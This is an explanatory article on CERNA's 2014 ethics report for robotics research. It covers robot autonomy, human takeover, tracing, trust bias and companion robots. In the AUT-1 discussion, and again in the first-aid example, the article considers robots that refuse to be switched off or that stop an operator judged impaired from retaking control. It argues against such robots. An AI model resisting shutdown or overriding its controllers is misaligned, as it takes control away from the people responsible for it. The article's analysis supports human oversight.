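# CERNA's 2014 report on the ethics of robotics research

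## Where the report came from and what it asks of every project

CERNA, the French commission on the ethics of research in digital sciences and technologies, published its first report, *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* ("Ethics of research in robotics"), in 2014. The report makes 26 recommendations to robotics researchers and the institutions that employ them. The recommendations cover how much a robot may decide for itself, robots that imitate living beings or influence people's emotions, and machines that repair or augment the human body. They have no legal force. CERNA gives opinions on general questions and leaves rulings on particular projects to the institutions that run them.

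Allistene, the alliance through which French public research bodies coordinate their work in digital science, created CERNA in late 2012. Allistene's founders in December 2009 included the CNRS (the national research centre), Inria (the national institute for digital science) and the CEA (the atomic and alternative energies commission). The idea of a national committee came from the CNRS's ethics committee, which spent a year on digital research and held ten meetings and ten hearings. Mariani's *Pour une éthique de la Recherche en Sciences et Technologies de l'Information* (2014) reports the committee's conclusion that the big problems of digital technology, from spam to voting machines, had surfaced only after fast and massive deployment, and that nobody had thought about them enough during the research. Inria reached similar conclusions in a separate report. The two bodies presented their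 findings together in January 2010 and agreed to set up a commission, though this took almost three more years.

Dauchet (2014), then president of the newly formed CERNA, described it in *Les informaticiens et l'éthique du numérique*. It had 19 members, half of them technologists and half from law, philosophy and sociology, with one seat each for the data protection authority and the national bioethics committee. CERNA studied research and how researchers carry it out. Dauchet considered the uses of digital technology too broad a field to cover, so CERNA would not, for instance, rule on whether Facebook is a good thing.

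### How CERNA made the report

Allistene asked the commission how far, and in what way, researchers should take ethical constraints into account when defining a project and when carrying it out. It also asked what responsibility researchers bear for the actions of robots they design, whether existing law is adequate, and how it should change. It named the sensitive issues of the time: military robots, robots in palliative care and child care, the limits of a robot's power to decide, and machines that simulate emotion.

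Raja Chatila led the six-person working group that prepared the report. He was a CNRS roboticist and, at the time, president of the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international engineers' association. The other members were Max Dauchet, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Alexei Grinbaum and Catherine Tessier from the commission, and Laurence Devillers, a professor at Paris-Sorbonne, from outside it. The group met once or twice a month and heard nine people. Two came from companies (Aldebaran, which made the small humanoid robot Nao, and the drone maker Parrot), four were researchers in robotics and human-machine interaction, and the others were a child psychiatrist, a jurist and a teacher from the research centre of the Saint-Cyr military academy. None of the nine represented patients or buyers of robots, although the report recommends that researchers deliberate with future users.

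The group agreed with its witnesses not to attribute contributions by name, so that they could speak freely. As a result, readers cannot tell whose experience informed a given recommendation. The full commission followed the work in its plenary meetings every two months, examined a first draft in depth, and adopted the text unanimously after amendments. The first printing was 100 copies, and CERNA also put the text online.

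### What counts as a robot

CERNA defines a robot as a physical machine that acquires data through sensors, interprets the data to produce knowledge, decides on and plans actions, and carries them out in the physical world. It may also communicate with people or other machines, and it may learn by modifying its own functioning based on past experience. The ability to move, in whole or in part, is necessary but not sufficient.

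A driverless car meets every part of the definition of a robot. A driverless metro does not, because it only controls its speed along the rails and has no representation of its surroundings. An aircraft's autopilot is also excluded, because it corrects for wind but cannot choose another destination. A machine that monitors a patient's vital signs and sounds an alarm can sense and interpret, but it is not a robot because its action is not material.

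In 2014, surgeons controlled every movement of a surgical robot, and the machine did not interpret or decide anything. CERNA therefore says it is not a "complete robot", but the report still covers it because its design and control come out of robotics research. The report treats exoskeletons, prosthetic hands controlled by the wearer's nerves, and automatic parking in cars the same way. For a project leader, whether the team is developing robotic functions therefore matters much more than whether the finished product counts as a robot.

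CERNA's definition of a robot excludes software alone, such as chatbots, trading programs and data-analysis tools, because it considers their ethical questions different in nature and common to everything digital. The same dialogue software is therefore excluded when it runs on a website but included when it drives a machine that moves. The exclusion matters less for the nine general recommendations, which CERNA intends for digital research as a whole.

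The report also excludes industrial robots. They had worked for decades on production sites under strict protocols, and CERNA saw no ethical question there specific to researchers. It called the effects of robots on the organisation of work important but placed them outside its scope. This follows from a remit confined to research, but it leaves out the subject many people would first want an ethics commission to address.

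The third omission is something Allistene had requested, an analysis of current law and proposals to change it. CERNA replied that such proposals would be premature at the research stage, when the field's uses were only beginning to emerge, and contrary to the spirit of its opinion. It pointed instead to RoboLaw, a European project on regulating robotics that had delivered its final report that September.

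### How to read the 26 recommendations

CERNA labels each recommendation with a three-letter code and a number. Nine are general (GEN), seven concern autonomy and decision-making (AUT), six concern the imitation of life and emotional interaction (IVI, from the French *imitation du vivant*), and four concern repair and augmentation (RAH). Before stating them, CERNA works through use cases on robots among people, medical robots, and robots in defence and security, and gives the codes of the relevant recommendations in brackets. In discussing robots that assist surgeons, for example, it cites AUT-1, AUT-3 and AUT-6 and remarks that the patient's life may depend on them.

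A project leader can start from the nearest use case, note the codes it cites and look up the matching recommendations. It helps to read the neighbouring recommendations too, because the cross-references are not always accurate. For example, a sentence about films that blur the line between the natural and the artificial cites IVI-4, which concerns children.

CERNA chose to equip researchers to raise ethical questions themselves as they work, rather than set norms. It reasoned that the uses of robots spread quickly and unpredictably, so rules based on today's moral judgement might soon be obsolete.

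This choice shows in the wording of the recommendations, so the verb is the first thing to check when judging a project by the report. Often the researcher only has to consider a question. AUT-1, for example, requires researchers to consider when a human may take control from the robot and when the robot may take it from the human, but CERNA does not say what the answer should be. Other recommendations require a step. Under IVI-2, a team that aims at a near-perfect resemblance to a living being must consult its institution's operational ethics committee, which rules on individual projects. A few require a result, most plainly RAH-3, under which a person must be able to have an augmentation device removed without harm and without losing the use of their original functions.

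CERNA's recommendations call for different kinds of evidence. A reviewer can test whether a device can be removed safely and can ask for the committee's opinion. If the team only had to ask itself a question, the reviewer has nothing to inspect unless someone wrote down the answer, and CERNA does not say that anyone should. Keeping dated notes of these discussions would help a team show that it followed the report.

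The English version is sometimes firmer than the French. In the working group's own summary for an IEEE magazine, Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017) ask researchers to investigate the possible changes of control and also to "specify the circumstances" in which they are allowed or mandatory. A reviewer could ask to see that specification. The commission voted on the French text, not the English one.

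### The nine general recommendations, in the order a project meets them

Some of the general recommendations are for institutions to carry out before a project starts. In GEN-2, CERNA recommends that research institutions set up operational ethics committees for digital sciences and technologies. It argues that digital research, like the life sciences, often affects human beings and society, and that case-by-case rulings would help researchers find out what good practice is. GEN-4 adds awareness and support for researchers and laboratories, so that nobody faces an ethical problem "alone and helpless". Under GEN-4, researchers also have a duty to refer their project to the committee "if necessary", during its preparation or later.

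GEN-3 recommends that institutions set up working groups and research projects in which researchers and legal experts, including some from abroad, study the legal side of the uses of robotics. An individual project can contribute to such a group or use its work, but cannot comply with GEN-3 on its own.

GEN-7 covers the design stage. A researcher who thinks a project's aims could have a major impact on users' lives should deliberate with stakeholders and potential users from the outset, to inform the scientific and technical choices. Elsewhere in the report, CERNA says the team should identify at this stage the robot's intended users, its possible areas of use and the other stakeholders. One of its examples is a telepresence robot that stands in for an absent pupil or colleague. The robot may change how people in the classroom or office deal with one another, which an engineer will not discover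 by working on the robot alone.

The weak point of GEN-7 is that the duty begins only when the researcher judges the likely impact to be major. The words "if necessary" in GEN-4 have the same effect. A researcher who sees no problem has no reason to consult anybody, even though an outside view would be most useful in that case.

CERNA's commentary on personal data goes further than its recommendation, GEN-5. The commentary says that a computer system must make it easier to trace how people use the data, and must support the right to be forgotten, anonymity, confidentiality and secure storage and transmission. In GEN-5, CERNA only asks researchers to consider whether a system that can capture personal data could include devices that make it easier to check that it complies with the regulations once in use. CERNA kept the recommendation modest because no designer can protect a robot in advance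 against every improper use of what it records. But a project that did only what GEN-5 requires would have done rather little, so the commentary is the better checklist.

In GEN-6, CERNA asks researchers to take into account that attackers may target their research and prototypes. Any computer system can be attacked, but an attack on a robot can have direct physical consequences. CERNA cites experiments in which people took remote control of a pacemaker or an insulin pump. Including prototypes matters because a laboratory may be inclined to leave security to whoever later makes the product.

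Under GEN-8, researchers should document the system, describe its capacities and limits, and pay attention to feedback at every level from developer to user. This is meant to prevent a break in understanding along the chain from designer to manufacturer, distributor, operator and user. CERNA gives the example of a household robot that can start first aid on its own initiative, for which this would be essential. For surgical robots, it wants clinical feedback to circulate through scientific channels independent of the manufacturers.

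The last two recommendations govern what researchers say in public. GEN-9 calls for measured and educational communication, because people are quick to draw conclusions about what robots can do. CERNA stresses this especially for robots intended for frail people, since the public has only a vague idea of what these robots can do. Under GEN-1, researchers who speak publicly on a social question related to their work must separate expert statements from personal opinion. CERNA applies this to predictions of a "posthuman" species, half human and half robot. Roboticists may hold any view on the matter, but they speak as experts only within their professional competence.

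### Who is responsible

CERNA bases these recommendations on a view of responsibility set out in the report's preamble. The uses of an innovation multiply so fast, and depend so much on how society takes it up, that scientists can predict the consequences of their research only in part. CERNA considers this unpredictability a reason for researchers to think harder about ethics, since their work transforms society whether or not they foresee how. In its view, researchers share in a collective responsibility for the effects but should not be held solely responsible. The recommendations therefore use "the researcher" to mean research communities and institutions as well as individuals.

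Grinbaum and colleagues use the car to illustrate the limits of foresight. Early on, even the concept of a traffic jam was hard to imagine, and nobody knows yet whether drones or driverless vehicles will have a comparable effect.

The report only partly answers Allistene's question about the designer's responsibility. It tells researchers that they must take part in the deliberation and gives them some idea of how, but it does not say how much of the blame falls on the designer when a robot injures someone. CERNA's contribution on that point is technical. Records of the robot's behaviour should make it possible to find the cause, which would help others apportion liability. In the case of a driverless car that must endanger either a pedestrian or its passenger, CERNA holds that scientists should inform the debate and society as a whole should decide.

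The report does not resolve the problem that a responsibility everybody shares is easy for each person to neglect. Only the operational committee of GEN-2 could hold a particular team to that responsibility, so enforcement depends largely on whether institutions created such committees.

### What became of the operational committees

As an example, CERNA cites Inria's existing committee, COERLE, the operational committee for the assessment of legal and ethical risks. Claude Kirchner chaired it from 2012 to 2018, according to *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025), a press release from CCNEN, the national advisory committee on digital ethics. He was also a member of CERNA when it adopted the report, so in GEN-2 CERNA was in effect inviting other institutions to copy an arrangement that at least one of its members knew first-hand.

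The CEA is the clearest case of an institution doing so, and it took seven years. Adomaitis (2021), in *Digital Ethics in France and the Operational Ethics Committee at CEA*, announced an operational committee for digital projects that was to start work by the end of 2021, with Alexei Grinbaum of CERNA's robotics group as the contact. He gave two practical reasons for it, that funding agencies require ethical reflection and that regulatory requirements apply to research projects. In September 2025 CCNEN (2025) identified Grinbaum as president of the CEA's "pilot" operational committee on digital ethics. A January 2026 conference programme from the Observatoire de l'Intelligence Artificielle de Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne (2026) gives him the same title, so the committee was still called a pilot more than four years after its planned start.

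Universities took a different approach, and many now have a research ethics committee (*comité d'éthique de la recherche*, or CER). Their national federation, the Fédération des CER, says they give advisory opinions on research that the law does not require to go before a *comité de protection des personnes*, which reviews biomedical research on human beings. Researchers apply because a journal or funder wants an opinion, or because they want one themselves.

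This growth should not be credited to CERNA. Some of the committees are older than the report: Fédération des CER's *Liste des CER de France membres de la fédération* (2021) dates Grenoble's to 2010 and Aix-Marseille's to 2013. Their criterion also differs from GEN-2's, since they review projects because they involve human participants, whatever the technology. *How to submit a research project*, from the Lyon committee, CER-UdL, explains that research on people goes to the biomedical committee if it aims at medical or biological knowledge, and otherwise can go to the university's.

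These bodies also don't have much power to stop a project. Consultation is neither compulsory nor systematic under the rules of the Université de Bordeaux's committee. The Toulouse committee advises but does not authorise, according to the *Règlement intérieur* (2024) of the Communauté d'universités et établissements de Toulouse. Access can also be limited. The joint committee of Tours and Poitiers received requests from outside but did not wish, for the time being, to examine files from beyond the two universities (Université de Poitiers, 2019).

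The national research bodies have similar committees with their own limits. A CNRS committee for the humanities and social sciences reviews how a project handles its data at each stage, rather than general principles. INRAE, the agricultural research institute, gives an advisory opinion on ethics but does not check legal compliance, according to its application form, the *Demande d'avis éthique*.

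Whether a robotics project can get an ethics review in 2025 or 2026 therefore depends on where it is and whether it experiments on people. The Université Paris-Saclay form (2025) excludes biomedical research. Under it, the committee can warn applicants about anonymity, confidentiality or the use of consumer software, but cannot certify that they comply with data protection law. In Burgundy and Franche-Comté, CER BFC (2025) accepts projects from several institutions, including the technology university of Belfort-Montbéliard, if the scientific lead holds a doctorate and takes part in the research. A team at one of these institutions that meets those conditions can apply there to test a companion robot with volunteers.

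A team that designs a robot to look almost exactly like a human, but has not yet shown it to anyone, would find it harder to get a review. IVI-2 requires the team to consult an operational committee, but the project has no participants, so there is no obvious reason for a committee on human research to take it. At the CEA, the team could go to a committee with digital ethics in its name, but at most universities it would have to persuade a committee set up for another purpose to consider the project.

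## Designing a robot that makes decisions

The seven recommendations on autonomy, AUT-1 to AUT-7, have very different implications for a vacuum cleaner and an armed drone. Before consulting them, a design team has to settle how much its robot will decide, what kind of person will interact with it, and who controls which function.

CERNA separates operational autonomy, the ability to perceive and act without help, from decisional autonomy, the ability to make non-trivial choices by reasoning. An automatic metro, which only controls its speed, has very little of either. The military drones of 2014 had only operational autonomy. An autopilot flew them between programmed points while a remote operator studied the images and made the decisions. Mars rovers such as Curiosity have a little decisional autonomy as well. They sort the ground ahead into passable and impassable zones and work out a short,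 safe path, but the control centre on Earth sets their goals. A driverless car has both kinds of autonomy, since it must tell pedestrians from objects and decide whether to swerve, stop or take another route.

The person may be an operator, trained to control the robot in their own field of work, or a user, who has no special training. A householder with a robot vacuum cleaner is a user, while a professional cleaner with a cleaning robot is an operator. The owner of a driverless car will be a user unless the driving licence comes to include training in switching the autonomous functions on and off. A designer can rely on an operator's training but has to assume that a user knows nothing about how the machine works.

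The team must then decide who holds authority over each function at each moment. A drone may steer itself while a human interprets its pictures. In *On the Ethics of Research in Robotics*, slides presented four months after the report came out, Chatila (2015) adds that this division can change during a mission. The team therefore needs something like a table of responsibilities, with a row for each function and a column for each phase of use.

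CERNA tells researchers to treat the robot and the human as one system when designing autonomy. Even if both behave exactly as the designer expected, the system can fail because each leaves the same task to the other.

### Taking control and switching off (AUT-1)

AUT-1 covers when the human or the robot may or must take control from the other, and whether the human can disengage the autonomous functions. CERNA gives the example of a robot taking control from an operator impaired by workload, stress or emotion, and asks what objective basis a machine could have for judging the operator impaired. A badly designed takeover can leave the human and the machine working against each other, or leave neither in control. A reviewer could ask for a list of every possible takeover, with its trigger, the time the human needs to respond, and what the robot does if nobody responds.

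In a home without an operator, CERNA asks whether a robot may, or even must, ever prevent a user from turning off a function or the whole machine. It leaves the question open except for toy robots, which it says people must be able to unplug like any simple appliance.

Letting a robot refuse commands has some merit, since a confused patient or a small child might press the button at the worst moment. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark on robots that receive unsafe commands, a simulated robot that always obeyed scored 70.2% on the measure of unsafe behaviour, against 25.8% for one that refused risky commands. But refusing an order usually leaves things as they were, whereas a robot that refuses to be switched off keeps acting because it has judged the human's judgement to be poor.

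Chatila, who had led the working group, was much firmer in his slides, where he wrote "Always enable human takeover". He also listed the case of a robot taking over from a "diminished" operator. Together, these lines suggest that a robot may step in but that the human must be able to take back control, presumably even if the robot has classed them as unfit. The commission had not settled on this view. In their 2017 summary, Grinbaum and colleagues, including Chatila, again asked when a machine should prevent an impaired operator from retaking control.

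The rule on the slide is still the better default for a project. A reviewer can test it by trying to stop the robot in every mode, and a team that wants an exception has to argue for it.

### What the human knows and believes (AUT-2 and AUT-3)

AUT-2 is one of the firmer recommendations because it requires a result. The researcher must ensure that the robot does not make decisions without the operator's knowledge, so that the operator is never mistaken about its state. Suppose a drone loses its radio link and heads home while its operator thinks it is still hovering. The operator's next command may be dangerous because it was meant for a hovering drone. A reviewer could ask for a list of the robot's state changes, the signal that alerts the operator to each, and a trial in which the team interrupts operators at random and asks what the robot is doing.

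AUT-3 is much less demanding. The researcher must only "be aware" of two effects on the operator: trust bias, the tendency to defer to the robot's decisions, and the moral buffer, a weakened sense of responsibility for what the robot does. CERNA attributes the moral buffer mainly to distance, either physical or created by the interface, so an operator watching a screen in the same room as the robot can have it too. Others can't check whether a researcher is aware of these effects. A better test is to have the robot deliberately give wrong advice during trials and count how often people catch it.

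As worded, both recommendations cover only operators, although users are probably more exposed. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues showed 176 people a video of a home healthcare robot that tells a fictional user to take medication at 4 pm, when the user remembers 5 pm. Participants put themselves in the user's place and chose what to do. Of the 166 who picked one of the two times, 68% followed the robot. Of the 35 participants who thought the robot was the most likely source of the discrepancy, 16 still followed it.

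The robot told half the participants that its records showed someone had changed the schedule from a tablet on the family's shared account. Only 22% of them blamed the user's memory, compared with 50% of those who got no explanation, but the explanation had no significant effect on which time they chose. An obvious weakness of the experiment is that participants were judging a stranger's memory in a video and risked nothing. The scenario also never establishes who was right, so the 68% measures deference without showing how much of it was mistaken.

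Training and a stake in the task seem to reduce trust bias, usually called automation bias. Among the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found this bias and four did not. All four that did not find it had experts doing their own kind of work, while five of the nine that did used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them.

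*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the West Point military academy with 702 similar members of the public in nine countries. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, but the study could not determine how much of this was due to their training and how much to the kind of people who apply to West Point.

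AUT-3 also overlooks the opposite error, in which people distrust a robot that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. A trial for trust bias should therefore include cases where the robot is right and the human is inclined to overrule it.

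### What the software can recognise (AUT-4 and AUT-5)

In AUT-4, CERNA asks researchers to evaluate the programs with which a robot perceives, interprets and decides, and to state their limits. Under AUT-5, researchers must in particular assess how far the software can characterise a situation correctly and distinguish it from similar-looking ones, especially if nothing else supports the decision to act. They must also examine how the software handles uncertainty.

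A system whose limits have been neglected tends to perform well in the laboratory and badly outside it. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) reports a notable drop in performance when fall-detection models trained on recorded data are used on live data from phones and watches. A reviewer should ask where the test data came from, which situations the software mistakes for one another, and what the robot does when a classification is uncertain.

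AUT-4 also covers programs meant to make a robot behave morally. CERNA expects their rules to be rudimentary and concludes that perfectly adequate ethical rules for an autonomous robot are impossible. The difficulty is applying a general principle to a particular scene that the robot may have misread. Grinbaum and colleagues also want researchers to examine how the program ranks conflicting moral values, a specific analysis that a reviewer can request.

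CERNA leaves it to society to decide whom a driverless car should endanger when it cannot avoid endangering someone. In the slides *Robots et éthique*, Tessier (2017), another member of the working group, raises questions that a designer would still have to settle. Should the car collect the number, age and social position of the people in and around it in order to choose? Could the owner adjust the setting, and how would a manufacturer advertise it? A team can settle the first question by choosing which sensors to fit, perhaps without noticing that it has made an ethical decision.

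### Predicting and explaining what happens (AUT-6 and AUT-7)

AUT-6 is the hardest recommendation to satisfy. It requires researchers to analyse how predictable the human and robot are as a system, allowing for uncertainty and for failures by either, and to analyse every state the system can reach. The number of states soon becomes unmanageable, since twenty components that can each be working or broken give more than a million combinations, even without counting what the human might do. A robot that learns also changes how it functions, so an analysis finished before delivery may not describe the machine a month later. CERNA acknowledges elsewhere in the report that learning can make a robot's decisions partly unpredictable, but it makes no allowance for this in AUT-6.

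A team building a learning robot for an open environment cannot fully comply with AUT-6, but it can do a coarser analysis that combines robot modes such as moving, waiting and stopped with a human who is attentive, mistaken or absent. It can also set limits on speed and force that learning cannot change, and repeat the analysis after each update. A reviewer could ask for all of this, along with a record of combinations that surprised the team in trials. Chatila's slides have a more attainable aim, to "design for resilience" against unpredictable events.

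Under AUT-7, the researcher must build in tracing tools from the design stage. Tracing means recording the robot's behaviour so that someone can later explain its decisions, at least in part, to roboticists, operators and users, at a level suited to each. If a robot goes round an obstacle on the left, an investigator should be able to follow the calculation that led it there. The recommendation has not been met if, after an accident, investigators have a video of what the robot did but no way to find out why. To test the tracing, a reviewer can pick an incident from the trials and ask the team to explain it from the records alone.

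CERNA concedes that complete tracing is impossible. According to computability theory, nobody can always explain a program's result, and results also depend on imprecise sensor data and on numerical constants whose effects are hard to explain. Neural networks have added a practical obstacle. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) points out that when a robot with a learned policy fails, an observer can see, for example, that the gripper closed short of the bowl, but not why, because the reason is inside the network. Researchers have begun to look for internal features that change when such a robot fails.

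A fluent explanation is much easier to produce than a trace, but it is not equivalent to one. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a robot guide dog that speaks phrases of up to eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right". A language model composes these phrases from the obstacles the camera detects and, in two of the three versions, from the planned path, but it never receives the calculation used to choose that path.

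Twelve people followed the robot along a corridor. Two were blind or visually impaired, and ten were sighted but wore eye masks. Their satisfaction with the explanations correlated almost perfectly with their trust in the robot (0.949). But some of the explanations were wrong, announcing turns that did not exist. Both visually impaired participants said they trusted the robot more because it sounded definite, which shows how people can trust a confident explanation even when it is unreliable. The correlation does not show that good explanations cause trust, because there were few participants and each rated both on the same questionnaire.

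AUT-7 can therefore work against AUT-3. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent, and relied on it too much. It recommends having people actively check the system's advice, for instance by asking them why it might be wrong. A team that follows AUT-7 should at least compare the robot's spoken explanations with its records and report how often they disagree.

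### A home robot that starts first aid

CERNA applies several of these recommendations to the example of a household robot that can start first aid, which it considers technically feasible. The robot may misread the scene and intervene when it should not, so CERNA refers to AUT-4 and AUT-5 and wants "excellent" tracing of every switch into rescue mode.

The report gives no error rates, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose that a person collapses once in 1,000 days, that the robot detects 95% of collapses, and that it raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days. Over 20,000 days, or about a year in 55 homes, there would be 20 collapses. The robot would respond to 19 and miss one. It would also start about 200 rescues on people who did not need one, so only 19 of about 219 rescues (9%) would be needed.

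For AUT-4, this means that a 95% detection rate, though accurate, gives a buyer very little information. Perfect detection would barely change the result, since there would still be 200 false rescues and only 20 real ones. Cutting false alarms to one day in 1,000 would make about half the rescue attempts real. The team should therefore state how often the robot raises false alarms per day of ordinary use, and how common the emergency is.

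AUT-5 draws attention to the sources of false alarms, such as someone napping on the floor, exercising or looking under the sofa. As a simple safeguard, CERNA mentions a robot that carries out certain actions only after a person confirms them in dialogue. If people answered in nine out of ten false alarms, about 20 false alarms would remain and half the attempts would be for real emergencies. But an unconscious person cannot answer, and neither can someone asleep without their hearing aid. CERNA insists that designers always consider the case where no exchange is possible. A sensible design would let the robot telephone for help on fairly weak evidence but require much stronger evidence before it presses on anyone's chest.

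The figures also affect what the robot should record under AUT-7. A log of switches into rescue mode would contain 219 entries but none for the collapse that the robot missed, because it didn't switch modes then. To explain that failure, investigators would need a record of the occasions when the robot evaluated a possible rescue and decided against it. Keeping that record would require more recording of people in their homes.

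They also weaken the case for a robot that refuses to be switched off. In about 200 of the 219 rescues, it would override a person who was well and wanted it to stop.

Actual performance can be worse than the illustration. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, used ceiling cameras to monitor seven residents of a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. The system caught 39 of 74 falls, and 45% of its alarms were real. That implies about 47 false alarms in 261 days of recording, or one every five or six days. The share of real alarms reached 45% only because there was a fall every three or four days. In a home where collapses are rare, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber real ones. Staff noticed only 21 of the falls, so the detector was useful for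 alerting people, but it was nowhere near accurate enough to start first aid.

### Armed robots

All seven recommendations apply at once to an armed robot, which cannot undo a shot fired by mistake. In 2014, remote operators controlled armed robots and the chain of command approved each decision to fire. CERNA thought it "not impossible" that machines would come to fire based on their own assessment of a situation. Grinbaum and colleagues went further in 2017, saying that robots and operators would very likely share decisions and that operators might delegate them entirely.

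CERNA asks on what basis an armed machine would decide to open fire. Its sensors may be wrong (AUT-4), or it may miscalculate its own uncertainty (AUT-5). The law of war requires it to tell combatants from non-combatants, which takes contextual and moral judgement that is hard to program. The operator may not understand what the machine is doing (AUT-2, AUT-7) or be able to predict it (AUT-6). The operator may also defer to the machine or feel less responsible for the result (AUT-3), and may have no chance to intervene (AUT-1).

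The commission also sees a possible benefit in keeping operators far from the fighting, since they are in no danger and should be able to act with more composure and reflection. But it also gives this distance as its main explanation for the moral buffer, and it offers no evidence on which effect is stronger. A project cannot assume that the benefit is stronger and would have to observe operators under realistic conditions, including how often they decline to fire when the machine recommends it.

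CERNA does not call for a ban on autonomous weapons. It notes that international humanitarian law governs military robots and that the United Nations is working on the matter. This fits its decision not to set norms, but it leaves researchers free to build such weapons once they have asked all the right questions, whatever the answers. Chatila comes closer to setting a limit in his slides, where he writes that a robot "shouldn't take complex decisions involving judgment". Telling a combatant from a civilian is almost certainly such a decision, so that rule would exclude most autonomous firing at people.

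## Companion robots, robots that imitate life, and medical robots

A companion robot can affect people through what it appears to be as well as through what it does, even if it never makes a serious decision. CERNA covers this in its IVI recommendations, and covers medical and augmenting machines in its RAH recommendations.

### Why imitation matters

Engineers often copy living things for technical reasons. Some tiny drones fly like insects, and a robot with six legs handles steep, broken ground better than one with wheels. But people attribute life more readily to a robot with legs than to one with wheels, whether or not the designer wants them to. CERNA notes that people form emotional ties even with mine-clearing robots and robot vacuum cleaners, which don't resemble living things.

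Affective robots are designed to encourage people to form ties with them. They display simulated emotions and adapt to the emotional expressions they recognise in people, so they behave differently with each person. CERNA divides emotion into a bodily reaction, an inner feeling and outward behaviour. A robot can reproduce the behaviour without the feeling, and recommendation IVI-6 describes a robot's expression of emotion in the human sense as an illusion.

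In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people feel uneasy with something that looks almost but not quite human, an effect known as the uncanny valley. CERNA treats this as a hypothesis that experiments have neither confirmed nor refuted, so designers can't count on unease to stop users from becoming too attached to a robot.

### Does a care-home robot need to seem alive? (IVI-1 and IVI-2)

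Suppose a team is developing a talking robot for a care home that reminds residents about meals and medicines, puts them through to relatives and chats with them. Europeans showed little enthusiasm for such machines in a 2012 Eurobarometer survey cited by CERNA. The survey asked them to score four tasks for a robot from 0 (rejection) to 10 (full approval).

| Task | EU | France |
|---|---|---|
| Helping you at work | 6.1 | 5.9 |
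| Performing a medical operation on you | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Walking your dog | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Minding your children or elderly parents | 2.0 | 1.5 |

People answered the last question about their children and elderly parents together, rather than about themselves, so the team can't tell from the low score what residents would think of having their own robot.

Under IVI-1, the team must study whether the robot needs to arouse emotions or have a lifelike appearance or behaviour, given its useful functions. A robot that reminds someone to eat lunch needs neither. A robot meant to provide company is a harder case, because arousing emotion is arguably its function, so a team could justify almost any amount of charm. The team would do better to build a plainer version as well and test whether the warmer one works better.

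Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran this kind of test on a chatbot. They altered a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and keen on friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People found the warmer versions more engaging and likeable but no more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points out of 100). This is good evidence against simulated friendship in a robot meant to inform or remind, although the participants were a cross-section of adults using a chatbot, not care-home residents with a physical robot.

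There is less evidence about what a companion robot should look like. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash (2025), in *Wired for companionship*, combined 19 studies of 1,083 older adults and found that robots reduced loneliness by 0.59 standard deviations on average. Humanoid robots and voice assistants did not differ significantly from robot pets. A human shape may therefore be unnecessary, but the comparison was too imprecise to show that all three work equally well. For voice assistants, the margin of error was about one standard deviation either way, more than the average benefit.

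IVI-1 also covers the effects of a human voice or appearance outside the robot's intended uses. A resident might mention chest pain to the robot and assume it will tell someone, as a nurse would. The team should find out what residents confide in the robot during trials and decide how the robot should handle such messages.

Under IVI-2, a team must consult the operational ethics committee only if its robot has a near-perfect resemblance to a living being. CERNA observed that developers of companion robots in 2014 avoided the issue by not making their machines look alive. In the English version, Grinbaum and colleagues extend the duty to near-perfect resemblance "in any communication or perception channel". The duty would then cover a plastic robot on wheels if residents could not tell its voice from a nurse's. The team can check this by playing residents recordings of both voices.

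### Effects on residents and their visitors (IVI-3 to IVI-5)

Under IVI-3, researchers should consider how an affective robot might influence the user's ability to socialise. Grinbaum and colleagues mention both isolation and stimulation. In a care home, residents might talk to the robot instead of their neighbours, or the robot might give them something to talk about. A reviewer could ask the team to record how often residents speak to one another, join group meals and receive visits, before and after the robot arrives.

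Loneliness scores are a poor substitute for these measurements, since a robot can make people feel less lonely without increasing their contact with other people. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (2025), Murayama and Takase randomly assigned 73 lonely people over 65 who lived alone in and around Tokyo to four weeks with a small talking robot or to no robot. On a scale from 20 to 80, loneliness fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group. Contact with friends and relatives did not change significantly.

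In this trial, trained human operators, available day and night, read each person's messages and wrote sympathetic replies for the robot to speak. The trial therefore shows that kind replies delivered through a robot can relieve loneliness, but not that software could have provided them. The effect was also less than half the 7 points the researchers had considered meaningful when planning the trial.

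Companion robots may work best in care homes. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found larger reductions in loneliness in institutions than in people's own homes, perhaps because residents have fewer chances to meet others. They also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, which covers the period after hospital discharge, reports both positive and null findings for companion robots.

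Under IVI-5, a team whose robot may cause attachment must work with potential users and experts from the relevant disciplines to draw up a protocol for its design and evaluation. CERNA doesn't say how long the evaluation should last, but recent research suggests that ratings collected after one session would show the robot's appeal and miss the attachment. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer chatbots were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who had talked to the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month.

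The warmer versions brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health over the colder ones. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who increasingly wanted the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they interpret as a sign of developing dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, so avoiding extreme displays of affection would not be enough to prevent it.

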